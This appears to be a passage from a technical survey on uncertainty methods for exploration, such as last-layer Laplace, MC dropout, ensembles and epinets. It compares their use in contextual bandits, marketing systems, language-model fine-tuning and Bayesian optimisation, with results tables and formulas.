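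All seven settings that the search chose across the methods were at the edge of their ranges, so better ones may exist outside them. The search also tried 25 combinations for each Laplace method and only three for each of the others, which gave Laplace a small advantage on the tuning task. This matters less on the other three tasks, where last-layer Laplace also did best.

On one A100 GPU, a run with the smaller model took about 30 minutes for the greedy and dropout agents and up to 45 minutes for the two last-layer Laplace agents. The epinet had the second-lowest regret and does not need the curvature computation that slows Laplace, so it is the natural choice when the extra time matters.

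#### Where and how much to drop out

The 2018 benchmark could not separate dropout's effect on training from its effect on exploration. In the moderation test, the greedy and dropout agents differ only in whether dropout stays on when they act, so the dropout agent's lower regret on two of the four tasks has to come from acting on random masks. Random masks gave no benefit on the other two tasks.

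Felicioni and colleagues kept GPT-2's pretraining dropout rate of 0.1. None of the other rates they tried on online comments did better, and 0.05 gave more variable results. They did not vary which layers use dropout.

*Deep Bayesian Bandits* (2020), a paper on a large recommendation system, applies dropout only to the second-to-last layer. Each random mask then acts like a separate output head on shared features, and the system needs to recompute only the last layers for each new draw. The paper reports good model performance with less computation, but no direct or immediate gain in production metrics.

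### What a greedy agent with pretrained features already achieves

Pretraining made more difference on these tasks than the choice of approximation. Felicioni and colleagues also trained a greedy agent that started from random weights, using a transformer with about 7 million weights. It got stuck on poor actions in all four tasks and never learned to moderate. The greedy agent with GPT-2 did learn, and on film reviews it did as well as two of the four Thompson-sampling agents. (The two greedy agents differ in size as well as pretraining, so the comparison doesn't fully separate those factors.)

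If the pretrained network already gives the right answers, there is little left to explore. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) measured how much fine-tuning adds on several question-answering datasets. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a layer's pretrained weights and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to them. At rank 8, a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs 65,536 trained weights instead of 16.8 million.

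| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Log-loss before | Log-loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 91.2% | 91.8% | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 51.1% | 76.0% | 1.66 | 2.61 |
| Circuit Logic (outputs of logic circuits) | 38.7% | 84.2% | 2.01 | 0.29 |
| MathVerse (problems with diagrams) | 50.2% | 51.3% | 1.75 | 4.76 |

Fine-tuning barely changed accuracy on ARC-Challenge or MathVerse. The model had already learned the ARC-Challenge material, and on MathVerse it learned little from the training data. Log-loss rose sharply on MathVerse and Winogrande, which means the fine-tuned model became overconfident in its wrong answers.

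A distribution over the adapter's weights can correct this overconfidence, and the adapter is small enough to make Laplace approximations, ensembles and variational inference practical again. Samplawski and colleagues compared these methods with MC dropout and others on language models with up to 14 billion weights. On Winogrande, the methods' performance converged as the training set grew. On OpenBookQA, where fine-tuning adds little, rescaling the model's confidence by a single number was competitive with the recent Bayesian methods.

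That last result is little evidence about exploration. Rescaling makes every prediction more or less confident in the same way and provides no random draws for an agent to act on. A method can therefore score perfectly on a calibration test and still leave a bandit agent greedy.

### Last-layer Laplace in production

LinkedIn has used last-layer Laplace in its marketing systems, with evidence from real users. *BanditLP* (Nguyen, Zelditch and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that decides which marketing emails each member receives. Neural networks predict conversions and unsubscriptions, and an optimiser chooses the emails with the highest expected revenue, subject to limits on unsubscriptions and on emails per member. Thompson sampling replaces the predictions with random draws before the optimiser runs.

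The engineers chose the method because it works on a network they already have. They can switch exploration on or off without retraining and extend the Laplace approximation to as many of the last layers as training and serving times allow.

Two adjustments proved necessary to control the amount of exploration:

- **Measuring it after the optimiser.** A temperature multiplies the variance of the draws, but doubling it does not double the exploration, because the constraints absorb some of the change. The engineers therefore measure how many of a member's chosen emails would be the same without sampling, and set the temperature to keep this overlap above a target.
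- **Calibrating without the noise.** Conversions are rare, so the system corrects its predicted probabilities with an increasing function fitted to observed outcomes. When the engineers fitted this function to the random draws, a higher temperature produced *less* variation, because the fit treated the draws as noise and flattened them. Fitting it to the ordinary predictions and then applying it to the draws solved the problem.

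The online test lasted seven weeks. The control group's emails came from the same networks and the same kind of optimiser, without the random draws. Each system updated weekly using only its own members' data, so the control could not learn from the other group's exploration.

| Outcome | Change with Thompson sampling | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +3.08% | +0.17% to +5.99% |
| Conversion rate | −0.01% | −0.26% to +0.23% |
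| Unsubscription rate | −1.51% | −2.25% to −0.72% |

This is the clearest evidence that exploration with last-layer Laplace helps in a deployed system, because little else differed between the groups. The fall in unsubscriptions is well established, but the revenue gain is only just distinguishable from zero. Nguyen and colleagues take the flat conversion rate as a sign that exploration helps in the long run rather than immediately. The flat rate also shows how well the greedy system was already doing.

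The formula in the paper raises a doubt about what the system samples from. The variance of a prediction, before the temperature, is

σ₀² + gᵀΩ⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the prediction, Ω is the curvature from the data, and σ₀² is the prior variance of the weights. The standard formula puts the prior inside Ω, so that data can overcome it. Here the first term stays the same however much data arrive. If the deployed code follows the formula, exploration never dies out, which is the defect that MC dropout has. That could even help in email marketing, where campaigns and members keep changing, but it would no longer be an approximation to the posterior.

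#### Why not Bayes by Backprop?

An overlapping group at LinkedIn built a second system, for marketing in the site's feed. Wei, Bencina and colleagues (2026), in *From Prediction to Incrementality*, tried last-layer Laplace and Bayes by Backprop offline and deployed Laplace because its training and serving overhead was much lower. They published no figures comparing the two methods' regret or reward, so their choice is evidence only about overhead.

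They did compare exploration with greedy behaviour, in a simulation based on logged recommendations. The training log contained very few examples of some actions, so the model's initial estimates for those actions were unreliable. The exploring agent started behind the greedy one, overtook it after about 50 model updates, and was ahead at the end of the 200 rounds. Its advantage was larger when the log was more biased. This is the same trade-off as on the Financial dataset, here with enough rounds for the gains from exploration to exceed its early losses.

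Online, the complete system raised long-term value by 7.20% over eight weeks, with an interval from 0.31% to 14.09%. This gain can't be attributed to exploration because the new system also differed from the old one in other ways. The old system ranked members by how likely they were to respond, while the new one estimates how much a campaign changes their behaviour, allocates campaigns with an optimiser, and can send nothing. Wei and colleagues present the gain as the effect of the whole policy.

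### Ensembles that share one network

Ten copies of a language model are unaffordable, but ten copies of its last part are cheap. Menet, Krause and Rahimi (2026), in *POETS*, apply this to models that generate text, where each possible answer is an action. Their method has no separate reward model. If a policy maximises reward while paying a penalty for departing from a reference model, its probability for answer a satisfies

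r(a) = β ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + constant

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A policy that makes one answer likelier than the reference model does, by a factor of e relative to another answer, therefore implies a reward that is β higher. An ensemble of policies is in effect an ensemble of reward functions, and generating an answer with a randomly chosen member approximates Thompson sampling.

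The ensemble members share the whole network and differ only in low-rank additions to the output layer. For each member, every answer gets a random weight drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean 1. These weights also have variance 1, as in the double-or-nothing bootstrap, so resampling should give about the right spread. For a model with 8 billion parameters, 16 members increased running time by 7.7% and memory use by 16.8%.

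The most relevant comparison is between POETS and ToSFiT, an earlier method that fits a Gaussian process to the rewards and trains the language model to imitate Thompson sampling from it. POETS was the only method that consistently reached the best sample efficiency on tasks ranging from writing help-page answers to designing quantum circuits, even though the reward on the circuit task was exactly linear in the features given to the Gaussian process.

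Menet and colleagues also compared POETS with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that keeps a single policy. When both methods trained on reused answers, GRPO overfitted to the early ones. On programming problems, GRPO with an equivalent fast-learning addition to its output layer overfitted to the visible tests, while POETS's gains carried over to hidden tests. Some of POETS's advantage may come from averaging over ensemble members rather than from exploration, just as voting helped Bootstrapped DQN.

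The design has the same weakness that ordinary bootstraps showed on the wheel bandit. All members start out identical, and if every answer in a group earns the same reward, reweighting does not make them diverge. The first success then depends on the language model's own randomness.

Prior functions address that problem, and *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses them in a reward model with about nine billion weights. The paper comes from Google DeepMind and shares authors with the epinet papers, but it uses an ensemble of 100 small heads, each with a fixed random network, which adds under 5% to the weights. For each prompt, the system generates 16 answers and shows a human rater the pair on which the heads disagree most about which answer the rater would prefer. For a question about the sentiment of a text, the heads disagreed least about "Positive."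 and "Positive sentiment.", and most about "positive" and "Neutral".

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this system matched one that had learned from 200,000 comparisons collected in advance. A larger model simulated the raters. The tenfold reduction comes from both exploration and updating the model as feedback arrives. Updating alone, with randomly chosen pairs, did much better than learning from a fixed dataset. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold reduction at a million comparisons, but they extrapolate a two-parameter curve well beyond the 200,000 prompts in the experiment.

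## Choosing experiments with Gaussian processes or neural networks

A chemist looking for a better catalyst may have the resources for only a few dozen syntheses, and an engineer tuning a large network may be able to train it only a hundred times. Bayesian optimisation is a standard way to search for the best input when each measurement takes a lot of time or money. It fits a fast probabilistic model, called a surrogate, to the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiment. The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, whose exact formulas are quick to compute with a few hundred results.

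### The loop and expected improvement

Bayesian optimisation repeats three steps until the budget runs out:

1. Fit the surrogate to all the results so far, which gives a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for each candidate input x.
2. Find the input with the highest acquisition function, a score for how useful a measurement there would be.
3. Run the experiment at that input and add the result to the data.

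Expected improvement, a common acquisition function, is the average amount by which the value at x would exceed the best result so far, with any shortfall counted as zero. If the best result is b, then

EI(x) = σ(x)[γΦ(γ) + φ(γ)], with γ = (μ(x) − b)/σ(x)

where Φ and φ are the distribution function and the density of the standard normal distribution.

In the earlier Gaussian-process example, the only observation was a reward of 1 at x = 0. Expected improvement peaks near x = 0.9, and is 0.096 at x = 0, 0.139 at x = 1 and 0.085 at x = 3. A greedy rule would measure x = 0 again, because the mean is highest there. Other acquisition rules include Thompson sampling and the upper confidence bound, which adds a multiple of σ(x) to μ(x).

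A bandit agent judged on cumulative regret pays for every poor choice, whereas Bayesian optimisation is usually judged on the best input it finds. In the earlier two-arm example, A had the posterior N(0.495, 0.01) and B had N(0.225, 0.25). With one pull left, the bandit agent should choose A. An experimenter who will keep using the better arm afterwards should test B, whose expected improvement over 0.495 is 0.093, compared with 0.040 for A. (The formula assumes that the test reveals the arm's average exactly.)

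### A Bayesian last layer in place of the Gaussian process

The neural-linear bandit agents grew out of work on this problem. *Scalable Bayesian Optimization Using Deep Neural Networks* (Snoek, Rippel and colleagues, 2015) replaced the Gaussian process with a network whose last layer is a Bayesian linear regression, so that computation grows only linearly with the number of experiments.

They ran each method ten times on five minimisation problems. The table gives the average best value found, for which lower is better.

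| Problem | Experiments | Random forest | Gaussian process | Bayesian last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin function, 2 inputs | 200 | 0.655 | 0.398 | 0.398 |
| Hartmann function, 6 inputs | 200 | −2.977 | −3.317 | −3.319 |
| Tuning a logistic regression | 100 | 8.6 | 6.88 | 6.89 |
| Tuning a topic model | 50 | 1,269.6 | 1,266.2 | 1,266.2 |
| Tuning a support vector machine | 100 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

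The Bayesian last layer matched the Gaussian process on all five problems, so its advantage is speed. Snoek and colleagues used that speed to tune 11 settings of an image-captioning model, running 300 to 800 experiments at a time. Each experiment took 26.6 hours on average, and they completed about 2,500 in less than a week. The best model scored 25.1 on a standard measure of caption quality, compared with 24.3 for a version tuned by a human expert. They did not run a Gaussian process at this scale, so the result shows that the method is practical but not that it chooses better experiments than a Gaussian process would.

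Snoek and colleagues used Gaussian-process optimisation to choose the network's layer sizes, training settings and dropout rates on a set of benchmark functions. The best version had three hidden layers of about 50 units and no dropout. They suspect that dropout makes the predicted mean too noisy. They also gave the surrogate a bowl-shaped prior mean, because most of a high-dimensional search space lies near its edges, but the best input is usually somewhere inside. In a cube with ten inputs between 0 and 1, for example, 65% of the volume is within 0.05 of a boundary.

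### How uncertainty grows away from the data

The activation function affected the uncertainty most. Snoek and colleagues found that with rectified linear units, the standard choice, the uncertainty could become extremely large and the search explored too much. They switched to tanh units, whose outputs stay between −1 and 1.

We can see why in a model with one feature, whose weight has a prior variance of 1. The only observation is a reward of 1 at x = 1, with noise variance 0.25. The table gives the posterior mean and standard deviation at three inputs.

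| Surrogate | At x = 1 | At x = 10 | At x = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, squared-exponential kernel | 0.80 ± 0.45 | 0.00 ± 1.00 | 0.00 ± 1.00 |
| Regression on max(0, x) | 0.80 ± 0.45 | 8.00 ± 4.47 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Regression on tanh(x) | 0.70 ± 0.42 | 0.92 ± 0.55 | −0.92 ± 0.55 |

The kernel returns the Gaussian process to its prior in both directions. With the rectified linear feature, a single observation of 1 leads to a prediction of 8 on one side and zero uncertainty on the other. With the tanh feature, the prediction and uncertainty stay bounded, but the uncertainty never returns to its prior value of 1. Real networks have many features that partly compensate for one another, but nothing in the training loss makes their combined variance grow sensibly with distance.

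The same problem affects the linearised Laplace approximation. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that far from the data, a ReLU network is a linear function of its input, and the Laplace standard deviation also grows linearly. Suppose the predicted reward falls by 0.5 per unit of distance, the standard deviation rises by 0.3, and the upper confidence bound adds two standard deviations. The bound then rises by 0.1 per unit, so the search always chooses a more distant input despite its lower predicted reward, and in an unbounded space it would never converge.

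Kristiadi and colleagues recommend setting bounds on the inputs and starting with random points spread across the whole region. These steps reduce the problem but do not remove it. They also suggest using other activation functions, or restricting the search to the area around the existing data, which reduces exploration.

### Seven surrogates, from two inputs to six thousand

The broadest comparison is by Li, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization*. They used expected improvement with seven surrogates:

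- a Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel, a rougher relative of the squared-exponential one
- an infinitely wide network, which is a Gaussian process with a kernel derived from the network's architecture
- deep kernel learning, a Gaussian process on a network's learned features
- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo
- its cheaper mini-batch version
- linearised Laplace
- an ensemble of five networks

The finite networks had three hidden layers of 128 units. The table lists a selection of the problems.

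| Problem | Inputs | Starting experiments | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branin function | 2 | 10 | Gaussian process and deep kernel learning about equal |
| Hartmann function | 6 | 10 | Gaussian process slightly ahead of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
| Ackley function | 10 | 10 | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo ahead of the Gaussian process |
| Lunar lander controller | 12 | 50 | Gaussian process best |
| Pest control | 25, all categorical | 20 | Infinitely wide network best |
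| Mobile network coverage | 30, half of them ordinal | 10 | Gaussian process best |
| Polynomials, random networks, setting a small network's weights | Up to more than 6,000 | 100 | Infinitely wide network best, Gaussian process worst |

On problems with up to about 30 inputs, the number of inputs does not predict which surrogate performs best. On the high-dimensional problems, the neural surrogates generally beat the standard Gaussian process. The infinitely wide network performed best there even though it learns no features, so the result supports using a different kernel rather than learning representations.

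How well each kernel fits random samples of a function also changes with the number of inputs. Li and colleagues measured this by the log probability each kernel gave to 1,000 function values, where higher is better. On the Ackley function with 20 inputs, the standard kernel scored −1,657 and the network kernel −2,070. With 50 inputs, the network kernel did better, scoring −2,316 against −2,789. These scores are an imperfect guide to search performance. The network kernel scored far higher on Branin, yet the infinitely wide network did slightly worse than the Gaussian process on the synthetic problems overall.

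Distances between points grow with the number of inputs, which explains much of the standard kernel's trouble. Two random points in a unit cube with d inputs have an average squared distance of d/6. Li and colleagues gave the kernel's length scale a prior with a mean of 0.5. At that length scale and distance, the Matérn correlation is 0.44 with two inputs and about 0.0000015 with 100, so in the second case observed results give almost no information about an untested point. The Gaussian process can learn longer length scales, but the prior discourages them. A prior whose length scale grew with √d would have kept the correlation constant and made a stronger baseline. The random-network problems also favour a kernel derived from networks, although that kernel did better on the polynomials too.

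#### Why ensembles did poorly

Ensembles consistently did worse than the other surrogates on the synthetic problems, and on several the best value they found stopped improving early. Li and colleagues attribute this to the small datasets. With few observations, networks trained from different starting weights ended up with more similar weights, and the loss stayed fairly flat along the line between them. Fewer training points could therefore produce less uncertainty. Adding networks to the ensemble made little difference. The result resembles the one on the wheel bandit, where the predictions of all ten networks agreed before any of them had a large reward in its training data.

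The ensemble improved greatly with more data on a function with 200 inputs, in a run that started from 2,000 observations and ended with 3,000. Standard benchmarks in this field rarely use more than about 600 observations.

#### Swapping means and uncertainties

Li and colleagues also built hybrids that took the mean from one surrogate and the uncertainty from another. In the higher-dimensional problems, the best hybrid combined the mean from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with the uncertainty from the Gaussian process. Replacing the Gaussian process's mean with that of the infinitely wide network also improved results on a varied set of problems. The networks therefore seem to predict better than the Gaussian process but represent uncertainty less well. The exception was the problem with more than 6,000 inputs, where the infinitely wide network was better at both.

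#### Computing time

On the Hartmann function, one run took 8 seconds with either the Gaussian process or the infinitely wide network, 49 with Laplace, 414 with the ensemble and 663 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. These differences hardly matter when each experiment takes a day. Tuning is a bigger obstacle. Li and colleagues improved Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on pest control by trying 200 network designs and running the full optimisation three times for each, which would be infeasible on a real problem. The infinitely wide network still did better without that search.

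### Conflicting results for linearised Laplace

Li and colleagues found that linearised Laplace did poorly on the single-objective synthetic problems, including Branin. Kristiadi and colleagues found that it matched or beat a Gaussian process on three problems: Branin, a two-input Ackley function, and a search for a 784-pixel image that matches a hidden handwritten digit. On the images, the Gaussian process did about as badly as random search, whereas Laplace found a close match in a few iterations. Results varied much less with a convolutional network, whose structure suits images, than with a fully connected one.

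The two studies' different networks explain only part of their disagreement. When Li and colleagues tried the other study's smaller network, Laplace improved slightly, but the ranking of the surrogates stayed mostly the same.

Another possible cause is how the studies chose the prior variance. Li and colleagues chose it from a grid by testing on a held-out 20% of the results, which is two observations when a run starts with ten. Kristiadi and colleagues maximised the Laplace estimate of the marginal likelihood, which uses all the data. In their regression tests on one to 200 observations, tuning the prior by marginal likelihood during training gave the best predictions, which supports this explanation. Even a single network with Laplace could beat an ensemble of five networks.

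### Searching a library of millions of molecules

Gaussian processes lose their practical advantage when researchers can run thousands of experiments. In *Target-Aware Bandit Allocation for Scalable Surrogate Optimization in Chemical Space*, Haddadnia, Chali and colleagues (2026) searched libraries of molecules for those with the best docking scores, which are simulated estimates of how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. In the main tests, on libraries of 2 to 5 million molecules, they chose 5,000 molecules in each of 20 rounds, or 100,000 in total. An exact Gaussian process on that many observations would need a matrix of 10 billion entries.

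They used a network with two hidden layers and a last-layer Laplace approximation as the surrogate, and chose molecules by an upper confidence bound. They compared Laplace with MC dropout and SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that the network passes through during training. Laplace retrieved the top molecules best or most consistently, particularly when the surrogate scored the whole library in every round. The ranking of the three methods varied more when the surrogate scored only part of the library.

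The comparison tests only part of the posterior, because the upper confidence bound ranks molecules by their individual means and standard deviations and does not use correlations between predictions. A batch of 5,000 may therefore contain many near-duplicates. Comparing the results with a ranking by predicted score alone would show how much the Laplace uncertainty contributed.

To avoid scoring the whole library, Haddadnia and colleagues grouped similar molecules into clusters and treated each cluster as an arm of a bandit. As the number of clusters grew, epsilon-greedy got much worse, whereas a rule that gave a bonus to rarely tried clusters still found nearly as many of the top 100 molecules as scoring everything. Clusters of random molecules did much worse than clusters of chemically similar ones. On a library of 96 million molecules, using 100 clusters reduced the number of predictions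 about a hundredfold but shortened the optimisation loop only from 2,720 to 2,267 seconds.

### Language models as surrogates

A molecule or a list of categories has no obvious distance for a kernel to use, but it can be written as text. Xiang, Xu and Lu (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with variational Bayesian last layer for high-dimensional Bayesian optimization*, fine-tuned GPT-2 with low-rank adapters to predict the result of an experiment from its description. Their last layer is a Bayesian linear regression, but they train it together with the features. For an observation y with features φ and noise variance σ², the loss includes

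[(y − φᵀμ)² + φᵀΣφ] / 2σ²

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the output weights. The second term is the model's own variance at that input, so training adapts the features to the uncertainty as well as the prediction. If the features were fixed, the best μ and Σ would be those of ordinary Bayesian regression, so the method differs from neural-linear only in how it learns the features.

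Xiang and colleagues combined several such models with different adapter sizes and chose experiments by Thompson sampling, repeating each run five times. On a pest-control problem with 25 categorical inputs, their method reached a cost of about 12.63 within 20 steps, while last-layer Laplace took more than 40. After 100 steps it reached about 12.5. A small ordinary network with the same kind of last layer took nearly 120 steps to reach that value but needed 0.7 GB of memory instead of 3.5 GB. The language model therefore saved about 20 experiments, which is worthwhile only if experiments are expensive. Replacing GPT-2 with a model of 8 billion weights improved the results only slightly.

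In four molecule searches, the method was competitive with the best alternatives and generally did better than the Gaussian process. But the Gaussian process received a fixed chemical fingerprint of each molecule, while the language models received its formula as text, so the test compares representations as well as posteriors. An untrained language model did poorly, which suggests much of the benefit comes from pretraining.

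It is unclear how much the joint training adds. Snoek and colleagues got similar results whether they trained their features with the regression's uncertainty taken into account or added the regression afterwards. Xiang and colleagues attribute last-layer Laplace's weaker results to adding uncertainty only after training, but their full method also averages over several adapter sizes.

### Measurements that serve an estimate

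Some experiments aim to learn a quantity rather than find the best input. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* presents a method for choosing which unlabelled cases to label to estimate how well an existing model performs, for example on patients whom doctors never screened. The method simulates possible labels for candidate batches, updates the posterior with them, and picks the batch that most reduces the expected variance of the estimate.

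The imagined updates have a formula when the model is a Gaussian process. The researchers started with data from one of 51 clusters of cases and chose ten batches of five. The planning rule clearly beat both random choice and uncertainty sampling, which labels the cases with the most uncertain predictions. The rule can also use other posteriors, including ensembles and epinets, but a network has to be retrained for every imagined batch. The researchers therefore tested an ensemble with prior functions only on a toy problem with a single batch of two cases. The error of the estimate was 45 with planning, 136 with random choice and 162 with uncertainty sampling. Uncertainty sampling can do worse than chance because it may choose two similar cases, or cases from a region that contributes little to the estimate.

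The quality of the posterior still matters. When the researchers made the initial data less representative, the joint predictions of ensembles and dropout on unfamiliar cases became much worse, although both did well without that bias.

To learn a person's preferences, Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, choose which two behaviours of a simulated robot to show for comparison. They pick the pair with the highest information gain, which is the uncertainty about the answer minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the reward model were known. If half of the posterior samples give the first behaviour a 90% chance of being preferred and the other half give it 10%, the gain is 0.53 bits. If every sample gives it 50%, the gain is zero, because all the samples predict that the person is undecided and the answer would not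 favour any of them.

Zhou and Biyik draw the samples from a Kalman filter that works in a small subspace of the network's weights, like the one tested on bandits. The filter updates only on the latest answer, whereas an ensemble retrains every member on all the answers. It ran much faster than the other Bayesian methods they tested, including ensembles and dropout, and matched or beat them in the number of answers it needed and the calibration of its predictions. Robot policies trained on its reward models were competitive with those from the other methods.
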